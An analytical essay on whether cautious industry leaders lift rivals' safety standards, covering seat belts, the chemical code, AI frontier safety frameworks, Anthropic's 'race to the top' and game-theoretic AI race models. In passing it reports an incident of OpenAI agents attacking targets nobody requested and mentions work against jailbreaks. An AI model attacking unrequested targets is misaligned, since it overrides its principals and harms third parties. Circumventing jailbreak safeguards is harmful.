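# When Cautious Market Leaders Raise Safety Standards Across an Industry, and When They Do Not

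## How a safety standard passes from one firm to its rivals

A safety standard is a rule or practice meant to reduce harm. It can come from a single firm, a trade association or a legislature. Some firms adopt stricter standards than the law requires or their competitors follow. When one does, its rivals may adopt the standard too, or they may copy its wording without changing what they do. They may also carry on as before and charge less than the careful firm until it gives up the standard.

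The results can vary widely. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and gave the patent away, and the belt soon reached virtually every car in the world, according to Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety code, was less successful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that plants whose owners had signed the code did not cut their pollution relative to comparable plants whose owners had not.

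Since September 2023, some of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published frontier safety frameworks. These policies list the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and the safeguards that each one triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the usual mechanism. A company sets a threshold, such as a model giving novices real help in making a known biological weapon, and tests its models against it, typically before release and often during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy) and restricts what users can get the model to do. Most frameworks also name conditions under which the company would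 stop a release or stop development because its safeguards are not ready. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight specify when the company would halt development. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework online and comply with it.

### Paper, practice and harm

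The spread of a safety standard from one firm to its competitors can mean three things: that competitors commit to it in writing, by publishing a policy or signing a code; that they change what their staff and factories do; or that the harm the standard addresses falls. Two researchers using different meanings may disagree about whether the same standard has spread, and both may be right.

Written standards often fail to become practice because they take little effort to write. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the chemical code called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a member could in principle satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. They allow that a firm may sign and then do little out of naivety as well as deceit.

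Practice can fail to reduce harm even when everyone means it. Antilock brakes are a good example. They stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which keeps the car steerable, and on test tracks they worked very well. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a study for the US road safety regulator, compared crash records from 1995 to 2007 for vehicles with and without them. Cars with the brakes had 6 percent fewer crashes of all kinds, and light trucks and vans had 8 percent fewer. On fatal crashes the net effect was close to zero. Cars with antilock brakes killed fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often, with 9 percent more fatal crashes of that type, and Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the increase. So a count of cars with antilock brakes would have been a poor guide to lives saved. (The brakes did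 turn out to be useful in another way, since electronic stability control builds on them, and stability control prevents a lot of deaths.)

Even after carmakers installed seat belts, many people did not wear them until the law made them. DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a short history from the German patent office, notes that new cars in Germany had to have belts from 1974. Only around 60 percent of people wore them until August 1984, when a 40-mark fine took effect and the rate rose above 90 percent. The United States had a similar lag. Federal safety standards for new cars date from 1968, but Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, finds the largest gains in the mid-to-late 1980s, when states passed laws requiring people to buckle up. By his estimate, vehicle safety technologies of all kinds saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988.

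Organisational researchers call these gaps decoupling. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of their work, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where a practice does not serve its purpose. It argues that the second kind has become more common and more consequential. It also describes a side effect that should worry anyone who writes safety policies. When nobody can see whether a practice serves its purpose, organisations add monitoring and launch one reform after another, often with resources taken from the purpose itself.

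### Who pays and who benefits

A rival that does nothing may still benefit from the leader's care, because customers, reporters and legislators often cannot tell one firm's safety record from another's and so judge the whole industry. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a "reputation commons", a good name that all its firms share and any one of them can spoil. A free rider enjoys this good name without paying for precautions of its own. If every firm does the same, the industry takes fewer precautions than its own members would like. Publishing a good record does not necessarily solve the problem for a careful firm. Lenox argues that outsiders have little to compare the figures with, and that activists may even target the firm that disclosed them, because it is the one they can scrutinise.

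Barnett and King measured this sharing in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They tracked the share prices of other firms in the same line of business for five days after accidents in the American chemical industry. Before the end of 1984, an average accident lowered those prices by about 0.3 percent. Then an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the average loss rose to about 1.1 percent in the years that followed. After the industry created its code in 1989, the loss became negligible.

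The code made accidents at member firms less costly to the rest of the industry, but members got no more protection than non-members did. This is an unusually clear case of the free-rider problem. It is a little unsettling that the code reassured investors, given how little membership did to reduce pollution. Barnett and King suspect it did so because firms had begun to show their neighbours what went on inside the plants. If so, an industry can repair its shared reputation well before it reduces the harm it causes, and perhaps without reducing it.

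Nuclear power companies felt the same dependence on one another after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The founding chairman of the industry's own safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King).

Some firms work to improve their industry's reputation even when others contribute nothing. King and Lenox argue that a company like DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it can still benefit on balance. But it has few ways to make the others contribute. Lenox notes that American antitrust law prevents firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and a trade association can expel only firms that have joined it.

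### When copying pays

An inequality helps to keep the cases apart. It is a bookkeeping device and not a finding, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger model the decision to join the chemical code in a similar way: a firm joins if it expects the benefits across its plants to exceed the cost of membership and compliance. A rival copies a precaution when

*C ≤ R + L + p × F*

Here *C* is what the precaution costs the rival in a year. *R* is the reward from customers who prefer a safer product and recruits who prefer a safer employer. *L* is the liability avoided, in claims and settlements the rival no longer expects to pay. *p* is the chance that someone catches the rival without the precaution, and *F* is the penalty if that happens, whether a fine, a lost contract or expulsion from a trade body.

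The right-hand side omits the industry's reputation because a rival benefits from it whether or not it copies the standard. The exception is a rival so large that its own conduct affects the whole industry's reputation. For such a firm, *R* should include its share of the reputational improvement that its copying produces.

Take an invented case. Two firms sell electric blankets to the same retail chains, and the larger one begins to test every batch for overheating. The chains like the idea and ask all their suppliers to do the same. For the smaller firm, full testing would cost $4 million a year. It would bring in $1.2 million through extra sales and easier hiring, and it would save $1.5 million in injury claims. The chains seldom check, so the chance of exposure in any year is 5 percent, and exposure would cost the firm contracts worth $10 million. In millions of dollars, the right-hand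 side comes to

1.2 + 1.5 + (0.05 × 10) = 3.2

which is less than 4, so the firm declines. Now the chains hire an outside auditor, and the chance of exposure rises to 20 percent:

1.2 + 1.5 + (0.20 × 10) = 4.7

The firm starts testing because exposure has become more likely, though the blankets, the customers and the penalty are the same. The tipping point is a 13 percent chance of exposure. If the chance had stayed at 5 percent, the penalty would have had to rise from $10 million to $26 million to make the firm test, and a small supplier may not have $26 million to lose.

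This assumes that customers and recruits reward only real testing. Suppose instead that the firm can announce full testing, skip it, and still collect the $1.2 million. The reward then gives the firm no reason to test. Testing still saves it $1.5 million in claims plus the avoided penalty, but that totals only $3.5 million even with the auditor in place. The chance of exposure would now have to reach 25 percent before testing paid. A standard can therefore spread in writing but not in practice, because the announcement alone earns the reward and the precaution only adds cost.

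Firms do not always calculate like this. King and Lenox describe other ways a code might change behaviour. Managers may imitate their peers or come to share their values, and laggards may feel shame in front of other chief executives. Members may also pass on know-how, which lowers *C* and so fits the inequality well enough. Imitation and shame fit it badly, so they are the first explanations to check if rivals adopt a precaution that the inequality implies they should refuse.

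Chemicals, cars and data protection each test a different part of the inequality. The chemical industry tests detection and penalty, because for more than a decade its code had no outside auditors and no penalties for members who ignored it. Cars test customer reward, since a buyer can choose a safer model and pay more for it. Data protection tests cost, because a company that must obey a strict privacy law in one region can run a looser system everywhere else, but then it has two systems to build and maintain. If keeping two standards costs enough, it is cheaper to apply the strict one worldwide. None of these cases completely isolates one factor. Carmakers in particular answered to new laws as well as to their customers, so it is hard to say how much the customers achieved alone.

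### Leading in what?

A "market leader" is usually the firm with the largest share of sales, but "leader" can also mean the firm with the most advanced technology or, in discussions of safety, the firm that takes the most care. These may be different firms, so arguments about whether leaders raise standards can go wrong if the meaning of "leader" changes partway through.

In Lenox's account of the chemical industry, membership in the industry's programme was a poor guide to which firms were careful. He sorts firms by whether they joined and whether they really went beyond the law. Large companies such as Dow and DuPont did both, and he calls them leaders. Laggards, which tended to be the dirtier firms, joined for the cover that membership gave them and made little effort. Free riders did neither, and were mostly small or did little chemical production. Lenox also allows for a few "loners",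 which ran cleaner operations for their own reasons but did not join, in some cases because being associated with heavy polluters might have hurt their reputations.

Each kind of leader affects different terms of the inequality. A firm with a large market share can demand a precaution from its suppliers and drop those that refuse, which raises *F* for them. A firm with better technology can lower *C* for everyone by sharing a design, as Volvo did with its seat belt. A firm that is only more cautious gives rivals an example, but it does not change the inequality for them unless customers, courts or regulators notice and begin to expect the same from others. The chemical programme ran without the loners, who never joined it, but Lenox thinks it would probably have collapsed if its large leaders had left.

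## The case that a cautious leader pulls its rivals up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a careful company in the lead can deliberately get customers, recruits and governments to expect the same care from its rivals. He calls the result a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes how one company shows that a precaution is feasible, and market-like pressures then push the others towards it. It also clarifies that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

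Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He thinks the upward pull strongly counteracts this, and that people underestimate the pull because it works through many uncoordinated decisions.

### Techniques, recruits, customers and the press

His simplest channel is publication. A company that publishes a safety technique saves its rivals the research, which lowers *C*, the cost of the precaution to them. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. In a 2025 talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic had kept a team on it through years when it had no commercial value, and had published all of the work so that others could benefit. Rivals could therefore have copied it. To show that they did, he would need examples of rivals using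 Anthropic's methods to build or check their models, and some evidence that they would not have found those methods themselves a few months later.

The most original part of the argument concerns recruiting. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have said this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. A rival that had seen no benefit in X learns that it has been losing engineers by going without it, which raises *R* in the inequality.

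Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's staff were resisting Meta's promise of $100 million pay packages. A precaution that spared a company one such payment every five years would save it $20 million a year. Amodei said on a podcast that far fewer people had left Anthropic for these offers than had left other companies, and that some would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Something besides salary presumably kept them, though shares in a fast-growing company might do that as well as any safety practice.

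But a rival that loses engineers over X does not have to adopt X. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that rival companies were scrambling to keep elite researchers by using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements. The companies had noticed their losses, as Amodei's argument requires, but they had ways to respond other than adopting X.

Amodei doesn't identify X or any rival, and he gives no count, so the account rests on his word, and he has a stake in it. Becoming "more interested" in a practice also falls well short of adopting it. A fair test would check whether rivals were quicker to adopt the practices recruits cited than the ones they never mentioned. Anthropic could probably start with its own hiring records.

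Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a different doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He likes the dynamic but notes that Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so a candidate may praise a practice to get the job. The company that lost the candidate then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. That seems right, since the pressure depends on what rivals believe about recruits. But the pressure then favours practices that applicants know well, which may not be the ones that reduce the most harm.

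Recruits also send a message only to the companies they might otherwise have joined. Nolan describes people moving between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the message does reach some of the companies whose conduct matters most. It probably does not reach DeepSeek, which Amodei described in his 2025 talk as the first Chinese company able to go "toe to toe" with the American leaders, because few people who choose Anthropic can have turned down DeepSeek. This limits what recruiting can do but does not defeat the wider view, since Amodei does not rely on recruits to influence Chinese companies. His September plan asks governments to seek coordination with China, and anyone can read a published technique.

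Sorting is a more awkward problem because it affects even firms that share a labour market. If the engineers who care most about safety all go to the leader, its rivals keep the ones who care less, and fewer people inside those companies argue for safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety framework, writes that he thinks such frameworks have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously. He hopes outside pressure can lead indifferent companies to hire such people, but that becomes harder if the leader recruits them all. Neither he nor Amodei offers figures on where safety-minded engineers end up.

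Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers and the press. Good evidence would be contracts that require a particular safeguard, or a supplier that adopted one after losing a bid, but he cites neither.

Amodei's remaining channel is public risk analysis. He expects society to oversee the whole industry better when a company publishes a detailed account of what its models could do and how its safeguards might fail. Legislators and reporters learn what to ask, which should raise *p*, the chance that somebody catches a rival without the precaution. As Lenox warned about chemical companies, one firm's disclosures mean little if outsiders have nothing to compare them with. Karnofsky argues that other companies should publish risk reports too, so that outsiders can compare them. He says the resulting pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI. If this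 channel worked, it would leave clear evidence, such as a regulator using one company's report to find a gap in another's.

### Pulling from the front

Amodei thinks all of this works better for the company in the lead, which can "pull others upward with more force". He does not explain why, but some reasons are clear. A leader deals with more job candidates and customers, and its rivals cannot say that its precautions ruined it. Karnofsky makes the related point that an offer to slow down together is most credible when it comes from the leader.

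Amodei admits that the lead that helps a company spread its precautions also accelerates the field, leaving everyone less time to work out what those precautions should be. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's "top" still woefully inadequate, which makes this a poor trade, especially as Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can also pull rivals up from behind, though less powerfully. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but says Amodei's company is winning that race.

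Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. In a 2025 talk, he gave the early example of the first Claude model, which Anthropic held back for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic would give up a commercial advantage to be cautious, but no rival waited with it, so it is not evidence that its caution raised rivals' standards.

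Amodei's clearest example of rivals following is Anthropic's scaling policy. He said in the same talk that Anthropic was first to publish one and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. But Anthropic published it in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, when few people would have called Anthropic the industry's leader. If rivals copied it so readily then, leading the industry may add less influence than Amodei thinks. Anthropic has now been both behind and ahead, so someone could check whether rivals copy it faster today. Amodei says the track record validates his strategy, but he does not make this comparison, which bears most directly on the tension he admits.

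### What the scaling policies were for

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Karnofsky developed the idea with METR in 2023, with more modest hopes for it than many people assumed. He did not expect RSPs to bring about a voluntary pause in AI development, and he thinks it is a mistake to get careful companies to slow down alone while others rush ahead. He had three other goals.

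One effect was pressure inside the company. A company that has publicly said a model with certain capabilities needs a certain safeguard will be embarrassed to reach those capabilities without it, so it works harder to have the safeguard ready. Karnofsky's strongest example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks users play to get a model past its restrictions, on questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems and keep them cheap to run. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and get the partners who serve its models to run the same filters. Busy people in many departments had to cooperate, and Karnofsky believes they would not have done so without the RSP.

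Karnofsky is unsure that the result justified the effort. One reader, replying under his essay, guessed that about ten hours of work would still jailbreak basically any model, but had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky calls the record on security mixed. The RSP brought more staff and more work on limiting how much data could leave Anthropic's network, perhaps in place of duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. These are all effects on the company that made the promise. A rival faces the same pressure only if it makes a similar promise and has people who will insist that it keep it.

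Another goal was to give regulators something to build on. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate, regulators will much more easily require practices that AI companies already carry out than practices nobody has tried. The policymakers he has dealt with care a great deal about whether a precaution is feasible without slowing the industry. A leader that adopts one shows that *C* is bearable, and a law can then penalize companies that don't adopt it. This channel is the easiest to trace because policies and statutes have dates. Companies began publishing frameworks in 2023, and California later required large developers to have one. That order of events fits Karnofsky's account, but it doesn't establish what legislators would have done without the example. He also acknowledges that this channel has achieved little so far. The most promising laws mostly require a company to have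 a policy, and none comes close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei likewise committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. By November, a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped. But the essay was partly a response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and that incident could have moved the White House on its own.

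Karnofsky's last goal was shared knowledge of the risks. He wanted companies to tie their tests of dangerous capabilities to specific threats, so that people inside and outside could agree on when a model had become dangerous. He thinks this has partly worked, and that companies have responded to stronger test results by admitting risks more frankly and spending more on safeguards. He also says that, since Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, when colleagues consider changing a safeguard, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. His account carries some weight because he saw this firsthand, but it covers only one company.

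He once expected rivals to follow because companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and the wording would improve their conduct. He now expects some companies to do good work because their employees believe in it, and the rest to match the parts of it that outsiders can see. If he is right, rivals should copy a well-made public report more readily than careful internal security. They could also match the report while neglecting the work behind it.

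Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He argues that if Anthropic gave business needs almost no weight, it would stop being competitive, and other developers would have little use for its practices. He therefore sees part of a leader's job as finding precautions that rivals can adopt without much harm to their business. This makes the case that a cautious leader raises its rivals' standards more believable, but also narrower. It gives little reason to expect rivals to copy a precaution that works well but delays them by months.

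### Why organisations grow alike

Sociologists have an older explanation of copying that depends much less on calculation. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field come under pressures that make them more alike. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET. The federal government had slashed the funding WNET relied on, and the station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. DiMaggio and Powell call this coercive pressure. Imitative pressure is strongest in uncertain times, when managers copy their competitors because they cannot tell what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. WNET had many small, independent departments until consultants recommended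 a more top-down structure, partly to make it "seem modern", and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

AI companies plausibly face all three pressures. California's law is coercive, engineers who change employers take their professional standards with them, and since nobody can measure very well how safe a model is, an unsure company may copy a respected one. It would be a sign of such copying if a company adopted a practice without any legal or commercial reason, or soon after hiring staff from the leader. DiMaggio and Powell drew on fieldwork in publishing, public television and the arts, so their evidence goes beyond testimony, but none of it concerns AI.

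In his lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) limits their theory's three pressures to fields without fierce competition on performance. Where competition is fierce, competition itself makes organisations alike. AI companies compete fiercely on what their models can do. One could answer that safety hardly affects which companies succeed, so they could still imitate each other on it, but that stretches a theory built largely on nonprofits.

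Firms can also become more alike without getting better. As a young professor at Yale in 1979, Powell saw students dash into the bathrooms in jeans and bright colours before interviews with consulting firms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. Mowshowitz's candidates, who learn to praise X before an interview, may be doing much the same.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel found that a government with strict rules can lead other governments to tighten theirs. In *Trading Up* (1995) he called this the California effect, after the state that had led on car emission rules since the early 1970s. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain how it works in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* The government of a large, rich market bans products that fail its standard. Foreign firms that want to sell there redesign their products, and then prefer to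 make one version for every market. This gives them a reason to lobby for the strict rule at home, since it costs them little and burdens local competitors that lack the technology.

German carmakers followed these steps in the 1980s. They exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet its stricter emission rules. The German public was worried about acid rain, and Germany pressed the European Community for tighter standards. Those standards gave German carmakers an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while. In California too, businesses and citizens' groups often backed strict environmental rules together, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's brief on a later book by Vogel.

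Perkins and Neumayer compared car emission standards across a large sample of developing countries. Those that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Countries with more foreign investment in their car industries were also more likely to have strict standards. These are associations, but they come from the industry where the effect should be strongest.

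Elsewhere the pull looks weaker. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, used figures for American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at most a minor influence on how much industries in other states spent on reducing pollution. The two results may be compatible, because Vogel's mechanism requires a product that border officials can turn away, and a factory's pollution is not part of the goods it ships. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, which introduces a collection of essays on Vogel's question, reports movement towards stricter standards but also continued differences between countries.

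Amodei's plan for evaluators resembles the carmakers' strategy. A company that already pays for a precaution asks the government to require it of everyone else, which would help the company commercially even if its motives were good. But many AI precautions concern how a company trains and guards its models, so they are more like rules for factories than rules for car emissions. Perkins and Neumayer studied public standards because earlier research had already shown private environmental codes spreading through trade and investment, while a growing literature found that such codes did little or nothing for the environmental performance of the firms that joined. The German carmakers wanted a strict domestic law after they had already met one abroad.

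## The case that competition wears a leader's standards down

An AI company that holds a model back for more testing spends money, as a carmaker does when it fits a cleaner exhaust, but it also loses time, which its rivals can use to get ahead. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the first company to offer a new kind of system can sign up customers who will find it inconvenient to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. If those advantages are large, a company that delays for testing may lose a lot to a rival that skips the tests.

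The careful company then has to relax its tests or fall behind, and if it falls far enough behind, it no longer leads the industry. This can happen without a reckless competitor. Each company can trim its precautions slightly because the others have trimmed theirs, until the whole industry is taking risks that none of them would have chosen.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this argument into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

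*c − s*

so every precaution counts directly against it. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability *s* the AI works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. The precautions of the losing teams make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

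Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick (a Nash equilibrium). The safety levels they pick depend on what the teams know about one another. In the table, *Δ* is the gap in capability between the top two teams.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, low *μ* | Chance of disaster, high *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *μ* / *en* | 1 − *μ* / *en* | 0 |
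| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ* / *e* | 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

Here *μ* counts as low if it is below *en* in the first row, *en* − *e* + 1 in the second and *e* in the third.

The bottom row is probably the closest to today's AI companies, which can try out each other's released models. Its formula comes from the second-place team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just under *s* − *Δ*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worth more when *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so *Δ*/*e* is the highest safety level the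 leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the enmity between them is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and still win. At that level, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the leader instead chooses 0.7, its score (capability minus safety) falls to 0.2, and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth about 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if it lets the leader win. The rival therefore cuts its precautions and wins, so the leader's extra caution raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to just over 70 percent.

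With a lead of 0.2, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.25. It could take every precaution if its lead were 0.8, or if its lead stayed at the original 0.4 and the enmity fell by half.

Setting *μ* to 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
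| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more hostility between them increase the danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats a large field. The authors were more surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak will take big risks, and so will a leader that can see a rival close behind.

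These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that caution always slows a team down. The model has no customers who prefer a safer product, no courts and no regulators, so it has no terms like *R*, *L* or *p × F* in the earlier inequality. The teams also choose only once. Askell and colleagues warn that AI may not have a finishing line, and that being first may be worth little if latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle.

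In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the teams would settle for very low safety even in a race like this. He points to outcomes that every lab would prefer, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. In the two-team example, if the teams were exactly level, neither would take any precautions, and both would end up with nothing. If they instead tossed a coin and the winner proceeded with total safety, each could expect (1 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.6, provided the loser kept its word.

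### When a good example helps

Whether companies can reach such a deal depends on what each gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. The payoffs below are invented, and company A's comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

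If B is careful, A gets 5 by cutting corners and 4 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had been careful. In a single round, a leader's good example achieves nothing, because the rival gets more by exploiting it than by following it.

Now suppose that a company caught cutting corners while its rival is careful suffers an embarrassment that lowers its payoff by 2. The 5s become 3s, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all help.

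| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Being careful is now A's better choice if B is careful, but cutting corners is still better if B is not, so A has to guess. If A puts the chance that B will be careful at *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* and cutting corners is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A should be careful if *p* is above two thirds. A leader's example can help here because it gives rivals a reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Amodei's race to the top therefore needs recruits, customers or the press to first reduce the value of cutting corners against a careful rival from 5 to 3.

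Askell and colleagues identify five things that make companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust, and the other four concern the payoffs: a larger reward when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone cuts corners. Small changes in these payoffs can matter: if a company that was careful alone got 1 instead of 0 in the second table, it would need only a 50 percent chance that its rival would be careful too to justify being careful. Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research, more outside scrutiny, rewards for high standards, and correcting the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.

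They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize those companies for safety failures. AI customers can seldom judge how safe a model is, many of the people a model could harm are not customers, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. But AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival that cheats, which makes cooperation easier even in a prisoner's dilemma.

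### What newer models and an experiment add

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, much as in an assurance game. A leader may therefore do more by convincing its rivals that the danger is real than by simply setting an example.

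The newer model differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on the effect of information. In the newer model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, firms cannot respond to one another, so learning that a rival is close can only add to the pressure on the leader. AI companies release models often enough to react to one another, so the newer result is a better guide to their behavior.

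The newer work supports the older on the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

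Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what one careful company could achieve alone. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. In the baseline, each puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one lab cuts this research to the very low level that would be best for the three together, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three cut to that very low level, it would fall to 6 percent, so the lone lab achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction.

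Rivals in this model respond to the careful lab by slowing down rather than speeding up, but they don't slow down enough. Competition also reduces the gains from safety spending. When Gan makes every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. These results come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's example and set the reward for speed to produce the assumed race, so the comparison between one lab and three is more useful than any of the percentages.

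People may not behave like the firms in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race of at least five rounds. Players moved one step forward if they chose Safe and one and a half steps if they chose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

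The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful. They found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of data from 338 players, the clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Researchers should repeat the experiment with both patterns as planned tests.

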